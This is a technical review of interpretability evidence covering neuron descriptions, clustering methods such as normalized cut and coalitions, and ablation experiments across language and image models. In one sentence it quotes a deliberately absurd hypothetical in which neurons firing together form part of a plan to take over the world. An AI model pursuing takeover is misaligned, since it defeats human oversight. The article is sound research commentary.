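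Some neurons looked polysemantic only because the tools were poor. The Titanic neuron seemed to have unrelated functions until Cammarata noticed that it was often active just before the word "boat". A tool had missed this pattern because it looked only at earlier text. In another model, a neuron fired mostly on "pr" but also on apparently random strings in web addresses. According to Cammarata, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *I Can See Everything*, decoding those strings revealed more "pr" words.

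Cammarata explains most of the remaining cases by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron develops new responses from old ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then also "diy", and then also "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy" but doesn't contain "iy".

This explanation is hard to test on a trained neuron because a determined reader can connect almost any two concepts in a few steps. Watching neurons during training is a better test, because if the explanation is right, new responses should be related to existing ones. Cammarata watched the least interpretable neurons he could find in a retrained copy of the original InceptionV1 and reports seeing this pattern. His finding would be more convincing if judges who didn't know which pairs came from the same neuron rated an old response and the new one that grew from it as more closely related than two responses from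 different neurons.

Even if recursive generalization explains why a neuron responds to both "iy" and "do it yourself," the neuron is still active alongside two different sets of neurons, so the problem remains for anyone searching for clusters.

### Why 1.7% and 90% are not comparable

The essay's figures of 1.7% and 90% measure different things in different models. As thezvi also points out, they therefore don't show that the share of understandable neurons rose by that much in three years.

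The 1.7% figure is the share of neurons whose explanation predicted activations well, while the 90% figure is a judgement about how many jobs each pole has. A poor explanation therefore counts against a neuron only in the first measure. For example, the ferry neuron has only one job, but if the model had predicted 10 instead of 8 for "canoe", the score would have been 0.63 and the neuron would have failed by the 2023 standard.

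The newer audit also counts poles rather than neurons. GPT-2's neurons have almost no negative pole, because their activation function never falls below about −0.17. Qwen's gated neurons can be strongly negative, and a neuron with an unrelated job on each pole counts as two successes. If 90% of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of neurons have one main job on each pole, and many of those still have two jobs in total.

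A fairer comparison uses the same model, GPT-2 XL. Cammarata re-examined it with modern AI tools and now estimates that about 70% of the neurons in a random sample of 500 have just one main meaning, the Hindustan Times reports. The sampling error is only about 4 percentage points either way. Because Bills and colleagues studied the same model, the rise from 1.7% must come from better tools and a different standard rather than from differences in the neurons. The two figures don't show how much each contributed.

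According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. He called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. His objection is hard to answer with more examples, because the two sides can agree on everything that activates a neuron and still disagree about whether it has one meaning. They could settle more by testing how well a short description predicts the neuron's activations, which doesn't require counting meanings.

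Nanda also doubts that readable neurons would give a complete picture. In a deliberately absurd example from the Hindustan Times account, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. The point applies to clusters generally, because what neurons do together may not follow from what each one responds to.

According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. His figure and Cammarata's could both be roughly right, since knowing what most neurons respond to is a small part of knowing how they produce an answer.

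### What the technical paper tested

Goodfire published the promised companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, on 10 November 2026. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, rather than the dense model behind the 90% estimate. They also make a more careful claim. They write that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and argue only that a neuron's important activations serve a few functions that a short description can cover.

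To find those functions, they traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron in each context and which later neurons use its output, then grouped similar cases into what they call modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal importance. This is a better way to count functions than checking whether texts look alike, because it depends on how the rest of the model uses the neuron.

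AI agents wrote the descriptions by running experiments on each neuron, and Tigges and colleagues checked the results in several ways. Given only the description, a judge model distinguished passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text is seldom close to a neuron's topic. Even the description "boats" would do well for the ferry neuron, since random text seldom mentions boats, whereas passages about canoes would make the test harder.

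In a more demanding check, they ablated a neuron and then replaced its activations with values that a model had predicted from the description. In the range where the neuron is strongly active, the predicted values repaired 73% of the damage that any such replacement could repair. For example, if ablation raised the loss by 0.10 and at most 0.08 of that were repairable, the predicted values would restore about 0.058. This test is more informative than a correlation because it weights errors by how much they affect the model's loss. A model could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens, so the descriptions were not just summaries of the examples used to produce them.

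These findings all concern strong activations. Tigges and colleagues defend that focus by showing that weak activations matter little. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's expert blocks on every forward pass, the loss rose by only 2.9%.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, an outside study posted on the forum LessWrong, took that 2.9% as a limit and measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to stay within it. The share fell as models grew, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number rose from about 14,000 neurons per token to about 286,000, because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. The number also rose with size in the other three families of dense models, by between 1.4 and 6.1 times.

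The study found that the Goodfire result was somewhat too favorable, even for the model Goodfire tested. Tigges and colleagues left one expert block untouched, although it processes every token. With that block included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%. If all the neurons are ranked together, 12% are enough. The study is anonymous and its promised test of the 90% claim has not appeared, but this part of the argument is mostly counting, which other researchers can easily repeat.

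A prediction that depends on 286,000 neurons would be hard to understand even if each neuron had an accurate description, because someone would still have to work out which neurons act together.

### Descriptions that fail on other text

The most common mistake in interpreting a neuron is reading too narrow a range of text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most strongly activated single neurons in BERT, an earlier language model. A neuron's top sentences from one data set often suggested a clear concept, but its top sentences from a second data set suggested a different concept just as clearly. Each data set covers only a small part of the language, so its top sentences tend to resemble one another in some way. For example, a neuron that responded to both ferries and surnames would seem to represent only ferries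 if the data set were a collection of travel writing.

The same study found the equally coherent patterns for random directions mentioned earlier. Scoring a description on new text helps only if that text comes from a different source, because more travel writing would support the ferry description even if it didn't hold for other kinds of text.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the GPT-2 XL explanations that Bills and colleagues had scored highest. They treated each explanation as two separate claims. The first is that the neuron activates on all the text that fits the explanation and on no other text. In the ferry example, "canoe" is a counterexample because it fits "boats" but doesn't activate the neuron. The second is that the model uses the neuron to represent the concept, so changing the neuron's activation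 should change how the model handles that concept. Even these explanations had high error rates when tested on the first claim, and tests of the second found little or no causal effect.

The errors are more damaging because the descriptions were meant only to state what the neurons respond to, and they were wrong about that. The missing causal effects are weaker evidence, since a neuron could be one of many that carry a concept, and changing it alone would then do little. Both results concern explanations written with the tools of 2023, so they don't refute later ones, but those have to pass the same tests before anyone relies on them.

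### Neurons that recur in separately trained models

Another way to test neurons, without relying on anyone's interpretation, is to check whether they recur across training runs. Accidental combinations of concepts should differ between runs, so a neuron that recurs is more likely to reflect something in the data or the task.

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting point. They ran 100 million tokens through the models and looked for neurons in different models that were consistently active on the same tokens. Only 1% to 5% of neurons had such counterparts. These neurons usually had clear interpretations, and many fell into a few families, such as neurons that respond to a particular letter or to a position in the text.

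That low figure can be consistent with the claim that about 70% of neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning, because two models could both have single-purpose neurons but divide concepts among them differently. One model might use a single neuron for all vehicles, while the other used separate neurons for cars, trains and ferries. None of those three neurons would closely match the vehicle neuron on its own, though together they would. One-to-one matching therefore gives a lower limit on how much models have in common, and comparing groups of neurons could reveal more.

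In *Rosetta Neurons*, Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023) found matching neurons in image models with different architectures and training tasks, including models that classify pictures and models that generate them. Such matches make it less likely that a neuron's pattern is an accident, but they do not show how much either model relies on the neuron.

### What a neuron responds to and what it adds

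Most descriptions cover only what activates a neuron. The neuron's effect comes from its output vector, which is a separate set of weights, as the equation for a gated neuron showed. A description can therefore be accurate about the input and miss the output completely.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that makes the word "John" more likely after two unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by these inputs, but it has the same simple effect on the output in both cases. The automatic description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention "John".

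A single neuron added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. This is encouraging for interpreting individual neurons, but it doesn't show that each neuron has only one role overall. A neuron can add "ferry" in one context and, with its sign reversed, "tax" in another, without ever adding both at once.

Reading neurons can also be useful without establishing what they are for. In the companion post *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what activates them and what they add, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Detecting harmful text requires only that a neuron be active on it. To learn whether the model uses that neuron when it writes or refuses something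 harmful, researchers must change the neuron's activation and observe what the model does.

Clusters made by grouping neurons with similar descriptions have the same limitation. Two neurons that both respond to the Gospels may never influence the same prediction. The neuron that adds "John" may work with one set of neurons when the prompt is about the Bible and another when it is about passwords, and a description of that neuron alone would not identify either set.

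## Evidence from grouping neurons by activity or connections

Some researchers start from the relations between neurons and look for descriptions afterwards, instead of describing neurons one at a time. They usually build a graph in which each neuron is a point and each link between two neurons has a strength. They then divide the graph into groups of neurons, with strong links within each group and weak links between groups.

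### Building a graph and dividing it

The strengths can come from activity or from weights. For an activity graph, researchers run the model on a body of text, record every neuron's activation on every token, and use the correlation between two neurons' activations as the strength of their link. A weight graph needs no text because its strengths are computed from the model's weights. In a simple network, where each layer feeds straight into the next, the strength is the absolute value of the weight between two neurons. In a transformer, an earlier neuron affects a later one through the residual stream, so a reasonable equivalent is the absolute value of the dot product between the earlier neuron's output vector and the later neuron's gate or input vector. Neurons in the same layer have no direct link in a weight graph, so they are clustered together only if they have strong links to the same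 neurons in other layers.

Here is an invented graph with six neurons and seven links. The last row is used further on.

| Strength of link | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons it joins | 1–2 | 1–3 | 2–3 | 4–5 | 3–4 | 4–6 | 5–6 |
| Neurons it joins after a shuffle | 1–4 | 2–5 | 3–6 | 1–5 | 2–6 | 3–4 | 4–6 |

The standard measure of a division into groups X₁ to Xₖ is the normalized cut:

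n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total strength of the links that leave group i. The volume, vol(Xᵢ), adds up the links of every neuron in the group, so a link between two members counts twice. A low value means a good division.

| Division | Strength of links cut | Normalized cut |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} | 3 | 3/27 + 3/15 = 0.31 |
| {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6} | 8 | 8/16 + 8/26 = 0.81 |
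| {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} and {6} | 2 | 2/40 + 2/2 = 1.05 |

Minimising only the strength of the cut links would separate neuron 6 from the rest, which is not very informative. Dividing by the volume penalises tiny groups and favours the two triangles.

Six neurons can be split into two groups in 31 ways, but a real network has far too many possible splits to check. Spectral clustering finds an approximate answer. It uses the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the links to give each neuron k coordinates, so that strongly linked neurons tend to lie close together. It then groups neurons that are near one another. The researcher has to choose k.

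This algorithm returns k groups for any graph, including a random one. In the shuffled version of the example, the best division is {3, 6} and {1, 2, 4, 5}, with a normalized cut of 0.56. The original graph's 0.31 is better, but a proper test would compare it with many shuffles, which are called a null model because they show what the method finds when there is no structure to find.

### Clusters in the weights of image networks

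The normalized cut comes from research on dividing pictures into regions, and *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) applied it to the weights of neural networks. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) did a fuller study in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*. They trained small networks to classify pictures of handwritten digits or clothes, removed 90% of the weights in some of them, and divided each network into 12 clusters. For the null model, they shuffled the weights within each layer, which keeps the number of strong and weak connections but changes which neurons they join.

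Many trained networks had lower normalized cuts than their shuffled versions, although the result depended on the training method. Six large image classifiers trained by other researchers also had lower normalized cuts than nearly all of their shuffles. When Filan and colleagues repeated the experiment on pruned digit networks with four clusters, all ten networks trained with dropout had lower normalized cuts than all 320 of their shuffles, as did seven of the ten trained without dropout.

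The clusters were still far from separate. Dividing the normalized cut by the number of clusters gives, roughly, the share of a cluster's connection strength that goes to neurons outside it. For the networks trained with dropout, the average normalized cut was 1.84, compared with 2.04 after the weights were shuffled. This means about 46% of the connection strength went outside the clusters, compared with 51% for shuffled weights. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. With only two clusters, no network had a significantly lower normalized cut than its shuffled versions.

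To test why clusters form, Filan and colleagues trained networks on images of two digits side by side. In one version the digits were the same, and in the other the network had to add two different digits and give the last digit of the sum. In the second task, it helps to process the two halves separately before combining them. Networks trained on it were more clusterable relative to their shuffles than those trained on the first, but their normalized cuts weren't lower overall, so the result only partly supports the idea that clusters reflect separate computations.

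A cluster found in the weights may not have an identifiable function. In *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, Filan (2024) describes follow-up work with Shlomi Hod, Stephen Casper and others that compared clusters, found from either weights or activations, with random groups of the same size in the same layer. Removing a cluster generally reduced accuracy more than removing a random group, and it was easier to find an image that activated a whole cluster than one that activated a whole random group. But the clusters didn't seem to specialise in particular classes of image. They could have had other functions, such as detecting a texture that many classes share, but the experiments didn't identify any.

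### Groups of neurons in T5

In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) studied the part of Google's T5 language model that reads the input. They used an existing method called MoEfication to divide the neurons of each MLP layer into 16 equal groups. Separately, they scored how well each neuron's activation predicted the answer to 576 small yes-or-no problems involving word senses, facts or language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. They then checked whether the top 1% of neurons for a kind of problem were concentrated in some of the groups.

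They counted a group as specialised if a statistical test showed that chance would produce as many top neurons less than one time in a thousand. They ran the same test on random groups and on a model with untrained weights.

| Share of groups that counted as specialised | Untrained model, random groups | Trained model, random groups | Trained model, MoEfication groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word senses | 1.6% | 25.2% | 33.8% |
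| Facts | 0.1% | 6.1% | 21.4% |
| Language tasks | 0.1% | 0.7% | 12.0% |

The 33.8% for word senses is weaker evidence of modules than it seems, because a quarter of random groups also passed (middle column). The test treats the problems as independent, but a neuron that distinguishes one pair of word senses often distinguishes others. A random group can therefore pass if it happens to contain a few such neurons. The results for facts and language tasks are much more convincing because few random groups passed.

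Zhang and colleagues also added random noise to the groups that best predicted the answers to four language tasks, this time using 96 smaller groups per layer. Adding noise to 10% of the groups in the last four layers, about 3% of all the groups, lowered average accuracy by nearly 30%, to chance level. Once more than 6% of neurons received noise, targeting groups lowered accuracy more than targeting the same number of individually chosen top neurons, which suggests that the neurons in a group depend on one another.

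However, Zhang and colleagues did not compare the disturbed groups with other whole groups chosen at random. Disturbing the groups also harmed performance on five language tasks that were not used to choose them. The paper treats this as evidence that the groups' importance generalises, but it also means that the experiment doesn't show specificity, because the groups may support almost everything the model does.

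In *Unlocking Emergent Modularity in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Huang and Fu (2023) later put the groups to practical use. They fine-tuned ordinary language models as mixtures of experts built from the models' existing neurons, without adding parameters. Such groups can be useful for training even if each one doesn't have its own function.

### Modules that span layers in Qwen2.5

The method in Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, called ULCMOD, groups neurons from all layers at once. It doesn't use a graph. It starts from a table with one row per neuron and one column per prompt, in which each entry is the neuron's average absolute activation on that prompt, rescaled so that neurons are comparable. The method assigns every neuron and every prompt to exactly one of K modules and tries to maximise

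score = ξ × B, where B = K / Σₖ (1 / (|Uₖ| × |Sₖ|))

Here ξ is the average activation over all pairs of a neuron and a prompt in the same module, and |Uₖ| and |Sₖ| are the numbers of neurons and prompts in module k. The algorithm starts from a rough clustering. It moves each neuron in turn to the module that gives the highest score, then does the same for each prompt, and repeats both steps until no neuron or prompt moves.

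The second factor, B, prevents the algorithm from creating tiny modules. With 12 neurons and 12 prompts, two equal modules give B = 36, while splitting off one neuron and one prompt gives B ≈ 2. The uneven division would need an average activation about 18 times as high to score as well. The reported values of B for Qwen2.5-3B are about 95% of the maximum, so its modules must be nearly equal in size. With 20 modules, each has about 20,000 neurons, so a cluster like the six neurons for "an" could only appear as a tiny part of one.

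Yu and colleagues used 8,400 prompts, divided equally among coding, mathematics, linguistics, knowledge, translation, ethics and writing. They had another language model name each module based on the prompts that activated it most. With 10 modules, Qwen2.5-3B had one for algorithmic programming and one for writing. With 20, it had separate modules for creative, formal and professional writing. The similar names are encouraging, but they don't show that the same neurons were grouped together both times.

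To test the modules, they trained a simple classifier to predict a prompt's category from the average activation of each module, using 1,400 prompts they had set aside. With 10 modules it was right 74.3% of the time, compared with about 14% for random guessing. However, the best of the standard clustering methods reached 72.6%, even though its score on ULCMOD's objective was about 64% lower. So optimising the objective made little difference to how well the modules predicted a prompt's category.

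Yu and colleagues didn't report the same test for random groups of neurons, which is the most important missing comparison. Averages over random sets of 20,000 neurons might also distinguish code from translation, because many neurons respond differently to the two. The test used the seven original categories rather than the names that the language model gave the modules, so those names remain untested.

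Two choices in the method limit what it can find. Taking absolute values merges each neuron's two poles, which can have unrelated functions. Assigning each neuron to only one module rules out overlapping groups, such as the pairs in the four-neuron network described earlier.

### Coalitions in fine-tuned search models

If two neurons are active together and write the same thing to the residual stream, they may just be duplicates. Chowdhury, Nijasure and colleagues (2025), in *Hedonic Neurons*, looked instead for neurons that contribute different things at the same time. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B after fine-tuning the models to score how well a document matches a search query. Their simpler measure of affinity between neurons i and j is

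affinity = (1 − |cosine similarity of output vectors|) × correlation of activations

A pair with a correlation of 0.8 and a cosine similarity of 0.9 scores 0.08, while a pair with a correlation of 0.5 and a cosine similarity of 0.1 scores 0.45. A second version measures affinity by estimating how the effect of ablating both neurons differs from the sum of the effects of ablating each one alone.

To turn affinities into groups, the method borrows from game theory, which studies how players with different preferences form coalitions. A neuron's score for a group is its average affinity with its three best partners there. A division is stable if there is no other possible group in which every member would have a higher score. Checking all groups is impossible, so the algorithm samples 800,000 small ones and repeats four steps:

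1. Find each neuron's best partners in the sampled groups.
2. Draw an arrow from each neuron to those partners.
3. Find a set of neurons that can all reach one another by following arrows, with no arrow leading out of the set.
4. Record the set as a coalition, remove it and start again with the remaining neurons.

The algorithm therefore determines the number of coalitions, rather than the user choosing it in advance. A typical layer had about 500 coalitions with more than one neuron. About 100 of these were pairs, and one had over 150 neurons.

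Chowdhury and colleagues tested the coalitions by restoring their neurons to their weights before fine-tuning, then measuring the drop in a ranking score between 0 and 1. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on judging relevance:

| How the neurons were grouped | Drop in ranking score |
|---|---|
| At random, with matching group sizes | 0.02 |
| Similar activations, k-means clustering | 0.03 |
| Similar activations, hierarchical clustering | 0.04 |
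| Coalitions from correlations and output vectors | 0.09 |
| Coalitions from ablation effects | 0.14 |

Each of the first four figures has a margin of error of 0.01, so clusters based on activity alone did little more damage than random groups. The 0.09 is better evidence than the 0.14 because the method behind it didn't use ablation to choose the groups. The test used search data from outside the training set, which also makes overfitting a less likely explanation.

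Restoring old weights has no effect on a neuron that fine-tuning left unchanged, so a fairer control would use random groups that match the coalitions in both size and how much fine-tuning changed them. The drops are also surprisingly large. Fine-tuning raised the ranking score from 0.18 to about 0.75, so a drop of 0.14 undoes about a quarter of that gain. If that were typical of hundreds of coalitions in each layer, their effects could not be additive, because they would total more than the whole gain. Chowdhury and colleagues don't say whether 0.14 is an average over all coalitions or covers only selected ones.

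The paper also reports that pairs within activity-based clusters had negative "synergy", meaning that their neurons were redundant, while pairs within coalitions had positive synergy. But it defines synergy with opposite signs in two places. One formula gives positive synergy to a backup pair from the earlier table, in which either neuron alone is enough, while the other gives it to a pair that works only jointly. The two kinds of group clearly differ, but we can't tell which contains neurons that need each other.

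The paper's claim that most coalitions vanish by the next layer is also doubtful. As printed, the formula for linking coalitions in neighbouring layers matches neurons with residual stream coordinates, which are different things.

### How the studies compare

| | Filan and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Yu and colleagues | Chowdhury and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of clusters | Chosen | Chosen | Chosen | Found |
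| Null model | Shuffled weights | Random groups and untrained models | None, only rival algorithms | Random groups of matching sizes |
| Same members with other data or seeds? | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Labels tested on new text? | No labels | No labels for single groups | Only the original categories | No names, but activity compared with known search statistics on new data |
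| Clusters ablated? | Only in the later thesis | Disturbed with noise | No | Restored to old weights |

The third row shows the most serious gap. Filan and colleagues trained several networks, and Chowdhury and colleagues averaged their results over three random seeds, but a method could score equally well each time while grouping different neurons together. The stability test described earlier would check for this with little effort.

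### Why neurons are active together without a joint job

Even a cluster that recurs every time may contain neurons that do unrelated things, for example because they respond to the same topic. Suppose that 10% of a set of documents are recipes, and that one neuron is active on quantities and another on cooking verbs. Each is active on 5% of the tokens in every recipe and nowhere else, and they are never active on the same token. Their activations have a correlation of 1 when averaged over each document, as in ULCMOD, but about −0.005 when compared token by token. Clustering on the document averages would put both neurons in a "cooking" module even if they never influenced the same prediction.

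A shared upstream cause can produce correlations between neurons with different functions, even on single tokens. An early neuron that detects French might drive two later neurons, one that makes accented letters more likely and one that makes French place names more likely. If half the variation in each later neuron comes from the early neuron and the rest is independent, their correlation is 0.5. Holding the early neuron's activation constant would reduce this correlation to zero.

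If researchers count how often two neurons are active together instead of using a correlation, they can link unrelated neurons that are often active and miss related ones that are rarely active. Two unrelated neurons that are each active on 90% of tokens will both be active on 81% of them. Two neurons that always activate together, but only on 1% of tokens, will have a count 81 times lower.

Different null models rule out different explanations. Shifting each neuron's activations by a different random number of tokens keeps its overall frequency but removes any coincidence with other neurons' activations, so any clusters that still appear are due to frequency. Swapping each neuron's activations between documents on the same topic preserves correlations due to topic. In the recipe example, the document-level correlation would still be 1 after swapping, so topic would explain all of it. No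 shuffle can rule out a common cause, because the neurons really are active together. Researchers have to intervene on the model instead, either by fixing the suspected cause or by ablating the neurons separately and together to see whether they affect the same predictions.

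## Evidence from removing groups of neurons

Researchers selected most of the groups they have ablated for their relevance to a particular task. Ablating such a group often harms that task more than ablating random parts of the model does, but fewer experiments also measure the damage to other tasks.

### A language network in the residual stream

Neuroscientists locate the brain's language areas with a localizer, an experiment that compares brain activity while people read sentences and while they read strings of made-up words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, did the same with language models. They used 240 sentences of twelve words and 240 strings of twelve non-words, recorded the size of each unit's activation on the last token, and ranked the units by

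t = (average on sentences − average on non-words) / √(s₁²/240 + s₂²/240)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the activations on the two kinds of text. If a unit averages 2.0 on sentences and 1.5 on non-words, t is about 5.5 when both standard deviations are 1.0 and about 27 when both are 0.2. A unit therefore ranks higher when the difference between its averages is larger or when its activations vary less within each kind of text.

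The units are coordinates of the residual stream after each layer, not MLP neurons. LLaMA-3-8B has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 of them, so the top 1% is about 1,310. Zeroing a coordinate erases everything earlier layers have written to it, which is more drastic than removing one MLP neuron's contribution.

AlKhamissi and colleagues measured the selectivity of coordinates for language in 18 models and ablated the most selective ones in ten of those models. Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating the word "fool" when the top 1% were ablated, but completed the sentence normally when the same number of random coordinates were ablated. Zeroing the top 0.125% lowered scores on three language benchmarks by about 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random coordinates.

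The random coordinates matched the selected ones in number but not in activity. A random 1% would miss nearly all of the few residual-stream coordinates with extremely large activations. If the localizer picked many of these, zeroing them could severely impair the model even if they have nothing to do with language.

The experiment also gives little evidence of specificity. The selected coordinates responded more strongly to sentences than to equations or computer code, but this doesn't show what the model uses them for. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units can't understand its input and so can't do any task presented in words. People with damage to the brain's language areas, by contrast, can often still do arithmetic. On this evidence, everything the model does could depend on its language network.

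The same approach gave mixed results for reasoning. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for coordinates for demanding thought by comparing hard and easy arithmetic, and for coordinates for social reasoning by comparing stories about people with false beliefs and stories about outdated photographs. They then ablated the top 1% in ten models. In three models, ablating the coordinates for demanding thought did more harm on harder mathematics problems, as expected. Four models showed specialisation for social reasoning.

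The localizer may have failed to find the right coordinates in the other models. It used only ten stories of each kind, which is enough to locate the relevant areas in a human brain but not much for ranking 131,072 coordinates. Even if no coordinate distinguished the two kinds of story, the top 1% would still be about 1,310 coordinates with differences that each looked significant at the 1% level. AlKhamissi and colleagues also tested each ability with a single benchmark and used no model larger than 13 billion parameters.

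### Sixty-seven kinds of grammar

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) used 67 narrow contrasts instead of the broad contrast between sentences and non-words. Each came from the BLiMP benchmark and had 1,000 pairs of sentences, with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence per pair. In seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, they selected the 1% of residual-stream coordinates whose activation size differed most reliably between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

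They first split each set of pairs in half and repeated the selection on each half. Averaged over the models, the two halves shared between 63% and 95% of the selected coordinates, depending on the kind of grammar. When they instead split grammatical sentences into two groups at random and labelled one group "ungrammatical", the overlap was 1.03%, almost exactly the amount expected by chance. The selected coordinates therefore respond consistently to each grammatical contrast.

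They then selected coordinates on one half of the pairs and measured how much ablating them lowered accuracy on the other half.

| Coordinates ablated | Drop for selected coordinates | Drop for random coordinates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, set to zero | 5.3 points | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| 1%, set to zero | 7.6 | 1.7 | 5.9 |
| 5%, set to zero | 15.2 | 12.7 | 2.5 |
| 1%, set to a mean | 7.9 | 5.8 | 2.1 |

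The largest drop in the table is only weak evidence that the selected coordinates matter more than others, because zeroing a random 5% does almost as much harm. Mean ablation also narrows the gap between selected and random coordinates, but this may be due to only one or two models. In five of the seven models, average activations are so close to zero that zeroing and mean ablation give nearly the same results. Most of the extra damage from random coordinates therefore probably comes from GPT-2 XL, where average activations are often far from zero.

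The average drop of 7.6 points also depends heavily on two models. Accuracy fell by 20.9 points in Gemma and 12.7 in Mistral, but by an average of only 3.9 in the other five, including 0.8 in DeepSeek. The kinds of grammar with the most consistent coordinates didn't have significantly larger drops.

The main finding of Kryvosheieva and colleagues is that sets for different kinds of agreement, such as matching a verb to its subject, "these" to a plural noun, or "herself" to a woman's name, shared 15% to 23% of their coordinates. An agreement set and a set for another kind of grammar shared only 6% to 8%. The researchers interpret this difference as evidence that models treat agreement as a category.

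One of their controls weakens this interpretation. They replaced a noun or verb in grammatical sentences with another of similar length and frequency, which made the sentences odd but still grammatical. The coordinates that responded to this change shared 13% with the agreement sets, not far below the overlap between different kinds of agreement. Some of the shared coordinates may therefore respond to unexpected words in general. An ablation could have helped settle this, but they tested each set only on the kind of grammar used to select it.

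### Forty-six tasks in six larger models

Han and colleagues used attribution patching to select the top 0.1% of MLP neurons for each of 46 tasks, in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They then tested each set on other tasks.

Each task consists of pairs of prompts with different right answers. In one arithmetic task, "132 − 129 =" becomes "130 − 129 =". In one physical task, a hollow rubber duck dropped into a bath becomes a heavy iron chain dropped into a swimming pool, so the right answer changes from "floats" to "sinks". In one social task, Ali either praises or shames Wei in front of the class, and the model has to say how Wei feels. Han and colleagues kept only pairs where a model answered both versions correctly, and only tasks where it did so at least 60% of the time.

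They ablated each set of neurons by activation patching, replacing its activations with those from the altered prompt of the task being tested. On average, accuracy fell by 25.9 points when the tested task was in the same domain as the task used to select the neurons, and by 2.5 points when it wasn't.

| Domain of the selected neurons | Tasks | Drop on other tasks in the domain | Drop on tasks in other domains | Drop in this domain from other domains' neurons |
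|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4 points | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The average drop of 25.9 points mostly reflects formal reasoning, which has the largest drop and, with 20 tasks, supplies 20 × 19 = 380 of the 580 ordered pairs of tasks within a domain. Weighting the four domains equally lowers the average to 19.1 points. Many of the formal tasks are closely related, such as adding two numbers written as digits and adding two numbers written as words, so it isn't surprising that neurons selected on one matter for another. Even so, the contrast in the table is much better evidence of specificity than a comparison with random neurons. The neurons from other domains are good controls because Han and colleagues selected them in the same way and in the same numbers.

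The ablation method could still have exaggerated the contrast. Patching a neuron has no effect if its activation is the same on both versions of a prompt. For example, a neuron might help with every subtraction but respond identically to 132 and 130. Patching it would change nothing, although the model might fail without it. A small drop in another domain therefore shows that the neurons don't carry the information that distinguishes the two prompts, but it doesn't show that the model could do without them.

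Han and colleagues used zero ablation on one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B, to test whether it relies on the neurons. Zeroing neurons from one domain lowered accuracy in the other domains by only 0.6 to 0.7 points, so the model barely relied on them there. The drops within domains were also smaller than with patching. For formal reasoning, the drop was 32.9 points with patching and 6.2 with zero ablation. The weaker effect was still quite specific, since it was about nine times the drop in other domains.

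This also helps explain a conflict with the language-network results. Ablating the language coordinates left models unable to do any verbal task, while altering Han and colleagues' language neurons hardly affected reasoning. The first experiment erased residual-stream coordinates that separate English from nonsense, which a model needs in order to read a question. The second altered MLP neurons that help with narrower tasks, such as choosing between "stand" and "stands", and a model can often answer a question without them.

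### How far the sets extend

Two tasks in the same domain typically share less than a quarter of their top neurons. On the overlap measure described earlier, Han and colleagues found an average of 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. For two sets of 2,000 neurons, these overlaps correspond to about 457 and 117 shared neurons. Two random sets of that size in a model with two million neurons would share about two.

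The cut-off of 0.1% is also arbitrary. Han and colleagues repeated the ablations in Qwen2.5-32B with smaller and larger sets, and these are the results with the four domains weighted equally:

| Share of neurons selected | Drop within the domain | Drop in other domains | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 15.0 points | 1.2 | 12.9 | 13.8 |
| 0.1% | 18.3 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 16.3 |
| 1% | 29.0 | 6.2 | 4.7 | 22.8 |
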